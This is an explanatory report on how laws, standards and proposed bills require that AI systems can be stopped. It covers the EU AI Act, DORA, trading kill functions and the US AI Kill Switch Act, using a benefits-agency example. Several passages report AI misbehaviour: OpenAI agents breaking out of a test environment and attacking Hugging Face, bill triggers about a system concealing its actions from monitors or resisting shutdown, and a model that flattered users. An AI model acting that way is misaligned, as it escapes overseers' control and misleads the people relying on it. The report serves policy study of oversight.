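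Under Article 14(4)(e), the people overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The Act does not define a safe state. The provider must supply the system in a form that allows this interruption, so the agency's supplier would have to build the switch that the agency lacks. Providers must also test high-risk systems before selling them, and a sensible provider would include the switch in those tests, but no provision expressly requires the agency to test it again after connecting the model to its own payment and letter programs.

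Article 26(5) requires a deployer to suspend its use of a system and inform the provider or distributor and the national regulator if it has reason to think that using the system according to its instructions may present a risk. Perez calls this trigger "self-judging", because the regulated company decides whether it has been met. The deployer may also have no independent way to find the risk. Its suspension covers only its own use, so other agencies using the same model could continue.

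National regulators can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system, and a recall can include disabling systems already in use, but no public authority may press the Article 14 stop button itself. When a system breaks the rules, the regulator may first give the company up to 15 working days to act, though it can set a shorter deadline. If a fault made 20% of the agency's decisions wrong, the model could issue 12,000 wrong decisions in 15 working days. The agency's own duty to suspend the system does not depend on the regulator.

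Legal responsibility can also move away from the company that controls the machine. If the agency substantially modified its supplier's model, it would become the provider of that system. The supplier might still run the servers, but it would mainly have to give the agency the information and technical access needed to prove compliance. Perez points out that these duties under the Act are not aimed at stopping the system. Punzi and colleagues describe a similar problem for a company that builds a recruitment system on somebody else's language model. The company is responsible for the finished system, but may not receive the technical details it needs to show that the system complies.

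The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, and from August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. On 7 May 2026 EU negotiators provisionally agreed to postpone these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The agreement still needed formal adoption when Shelby described it in July. An organisation that wants to rely on the later dates should first check that the amendment has appeared in the EU's Official Journal.

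### Government policies and voluntary standards

The White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and train the people who operate it. Agencies must also arrange human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits significant harm. If a system does not meet these minimum practices, the agency must stop using it unless a senior official grants a waiver. This trigger is clear, but it covers only noncompliance, so an agency would need its own threshold for stopping a system that meets every practice and later develops a fault.

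Canada's directive comes closest to requiring a fallback. It sorts automated decision systems into four levels by their likely impact. For the top two, it requires a person to make the final decision, and contingency plans or backup systems in case the system is unavailable. But a department could meet the contingency requirement with a plan that covers only outages, and not a model that keeps running while getting more decisions wrong.

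Item MANAGE 2.4 of NIST's framework describes mechanisms and assigned responsibilities to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems that do not perform as intended. NIST's accompanying playbook covers more of the six questions than most binding AI laws do. Its suggestions include planning backup systems, setting thresholds for deactivation, considering how deactivation would affect other systems, and establishing criteria for returning repaired components to use. These suggestions are voluntary unless a contract or another rule requires them.

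ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and auditors can certify that the organisation meets them. Its guidance mentions rollback plans, ways to turn off features, and telling users when and how to override the system. Perez notes that these are matters to consider, and that none of them requires that someone be able to stop the system. The agency could therefore be certified and still have no way to stop its system.

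### Perez's survey of forty instruments

Perez compared forty AI laws, policies, standards and company frameworks from around the world. Only seven contain binding rules that let public authorities order a halt, require private parties to carry one out, or require systems to be built so that they can be halted.

Three of the seven laws apply to systems already in operation: the EU AI Act, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence and an older Korean law, the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization. In Vietnam, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and the responsible state agency can also require a suspension or recall. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. The agency's request doesn't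 depend on the company's judgement, but Perez doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because it belongs to the whole central government and no body exists to coordinate its use.

The other four target a service or its use. Under California's AI Transparency Act, a company must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has altered the licensed system so that it can no longer label AI-generated content. The customer must then stop using the system, but everyone else can continue. Two sets of Chinese rules let regulators order a service suspended or stopped, and Korea's newer AI law lets a minister, after an investigation, order a company to end a violation.

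The figure of seven in forty depends partly on how one counts. Perez separately counts thirteen American statutes on companion chatbots, though they address much the same problem and none requires a stop. Another twelve entries are international agreements, technical standards or company frameworks, most of them voluntary. If the chatbot statutes count as one entry and those twelve are left out, seven of the remaining sixteen have a binding stop requirement. Under either count, only three apply to a running system.

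The survey also leaves out laws on existing activities that now use AI, such as driving, so a robotaxi or a trading program may still be legally required to stop. More importantly, none of the forty AI laws fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when the system may restart. Leading AI developers Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have frameworks for delaying or withholding a dangerous model, but Perez finds no commitment in these frameworks to keep a running model stoppable.

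### Do financial rules demand more testing?

Many of the relevant laws and standards already apply. DORA has covered banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU since January 2025. Shelby points out that an AI system supporting a financial service counts as information technology under DORA, so a bank cannot wait for the AI Act's later dates. Since 2025, British firms have also had to keep their important services within impact tolerances, whether a disruption comes from an AI model, a database or a flood.

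DORA requires firms to test their continuity and recovery plans at least once a year, and after substantive changes to systems that support critical or important functions. They must also prepare and test exit plans for the technology suppliers that support those functions. The British rules require firms to test regularly whether they could stay within their tolerances in severe but plausible disruptions, including data corruption or the loss of a supplier, and to record the weaknesses they find.

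A firm could meet DORA's testing requirements without ever stopping a faulty model. Suppose a bank practises moving its loan decisions to a second data centre. If both centres run the same model, the bank has shown that it can keep making loan decisions after a fire at the first centre, but any fault in the model will be present at the second centre too. The British rules have a similar gap because they require a firm to restore the service, which can mean keeping the model running when it would be better to switch it off.

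The EU's rules for algorithmic trading, Delegated Regulation 2017/589, require both a kill function and testing. An investment firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses. It must know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel some orders without cancelling the rest. Automatic alerts must reach staff within five seconds of a relevant event, and compliance staff must at all times have access to the kill function or be able to contact somebody who does.

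Firms must also have a policy for using the kill function and be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorderly trading. Both are part of the continuity arrangements that firms must review and test each year. The regulation does not explicitly require firms to test the kill function on their live systems, so a cautious firm might test it only on a copy.

Another provision limits how many times a strategy can repeat automatically. Once the strategy reaches the limit, the system switches off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Such a limit might have contained Knight Capital's losses, since its router kept sending orders after filling the original ones. The kill function alone would have helped less, because it cancels unfilled orders and Knight's were being filled quickly.

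The benefits agency could borrow most of the trading rules. It could set a maximum number of refusals an hour, after which the model would stop until a duty manager allowed it to continue, and test that limit every year. Such rules are easier to write for trading because software can check an order's price and size at once, while a wrongful refusal looks the same as a correct one.

### Who should be able to order a shutdown?

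No American law written for AI lets an official halt a running system. When the government wanted to restrict Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, it used an export control. Legislators have since proposed more direct powers. The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July.

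The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, if the company that offers them earns at least $500 million a year from them. A lawyer at Reed Smith, interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, expects few companies to reach that threshold. Those that do would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend a single account or pattern of use, and shut the model down.

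The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate and follow one of four kinds of incident:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
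- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The company would have to preserve the model and its operating data, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order. The government would then verify that it had done so. Officials writing the detailed rules would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. The bill contains no express duty to test the switch, no expiry date for an order and no conditions for restarting the system.

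Progress has been slow. By October the bill had one cosponsor and was with a House subcommittee, according to Perez. In the Senate, John Kennedy, a Republican, tried to advance a separate AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent. The Express Tribune reported on 17 September that the attempt had failed, in *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Because a single objection can block unanimous consent, the failure did not establish that a majority opposed the bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, had already found no timetable for a vote on it or on two other AI bills. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, saw almost no chance of action before the November elections. In mid-November Feldgoise and colleagues still described kill-switch requirements as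 proposals. Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its term in early January 2027 will lapse.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order on 18 September to speed up independent oversight and advance the creation of a kill switch. An executive order can direct state departments, but a new duty on private companies would normally need a law. In 2024 Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown".

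Britain has been more reluctant to legislate and, according to Perez, had no binding AI statute as of July 2026. Its Financial Conduct Authority has repeatedly declined to write AI-specific rules because, Shelby reports, it considers detailed rules a poor fit for a technology that changes within months. A general duty to keep services running stays relevant for longer, but it does not specify who may order a model to be switched off.

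### The arguments over shutdown orders

Supporters of the American bill argue that the public should not have to rely on companies' promises. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, lawmakers cite the July incident in which an OpenAI model went beyond its test environment. Companies also lose revenue when they stop a model, while much of the harm from leaving it running may fall on others, so companies may wait for more evidence than the public would want.

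Critics worry first about what would trigger a shutdown. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argues that proposals leave it dangerously unclear who decides, what the switch turns off and when its use is justified. The bill specifies who decides, but one of its triggers comes very late, requiring ten deaths or $100 million of damage. Another is very broad. Read literally, it might cover the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, if flattery counts as a goal that OpenAI did not intend.

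The bill also leaves unclear whether it covers incidents that begin during tests. It excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", yet OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test when they broke out and attacked Hugging Face. The exclusion arguably ended when they left the controlled environment, but a company facing an order might dispute that. The published text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the incident, which may explain why it doesn't address such a case.

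An order might also come too late. The bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident, and an agent that takes one action every ten seconds could complete about 130,000 actions in that time. Officials also need to know which company to order, and OpenAI took four days to trace the attack to its own agents. Such orders therefore look more useful against a company that refuses to stop a known danger than as a first response. The duty to build the switch would still help a company that wanted to act sooner on its own.

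DW points out that the law would still rely on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. The maximum fine for disobeying an order is $20 million a day. For a company that had just reached the $500 million threshold, this would be about 15 times its average daily revenue from the technology. For one that earned $50 billion a year from it, the fine would be only about 15% of a day's revenue. Managers at the larger company might decide to pay the fine while they contested the order.

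A government could also abuse the power by threatening a company it disliked, or by acting on weak evidence and keeping that evidence secret. Supporters can reply that the government has already forced a withdrawal without publishing a specific finding, and that a statute would at least set conditions. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The bill would require a report to Congress after each order, but a future government could still avoid the new conditions by using export controls again.

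A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would be denied by default. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days. Neither request would automatically suspend the order, and the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision. Having the order take effect immediately makes sense if a system is dangerous, since a company could otherwise keep it running by appealing. But if the order was a mistake, customers could lose the service for weeks before a court ruled.

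The more an order would hurt customers, the more evidence it needs. Suppose 100 agencies use the same model, and a full shutdown costs each of them £40,000 a day. If a fault would do £20 million of harm a day, the shutdown is worthwhile only if the probability of a fault is above 20% (£4 million / £20 million). If every agency had a fallback that cut its cost to £10,000, the threshold would fall to 5%. If the government could prevent the same harm by suspending one pattern of use at five agencies without fallbacks, the threshold would be 1%. The bill allows such narrow orders, but officials would need to know enough about the fault to choose the right one.

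Perez proposes a power that would meet several of these objections. It would apply when serious harm was imminent, and would also reach the companies that host models or supply their computing power. Each order would identify the activity to stop, give reasons, and state the conditions for restarting and who may certify that they are met. It would expire after a short time unless officials showed a fresh need for it. The companies involved would have to agree beforehand on how to carry out a stop together. Any government would find this demanding, because officials would need working contacts at every company and a way to check that each part had stopped. A power that reaches more companies could also do more damage if officials misused it.

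TechTarget reports that some businesses, rather than wait for legislation, already ask AI suppliers for contract terms similar to a kill switch. The benefits agency could use its next contract to settle questions that the law leaves open, such as who at the supplier will answer calls at night, how often the agency and supplier will test the stop together, and what evidence the agency will need before it lets the model decide claims again.
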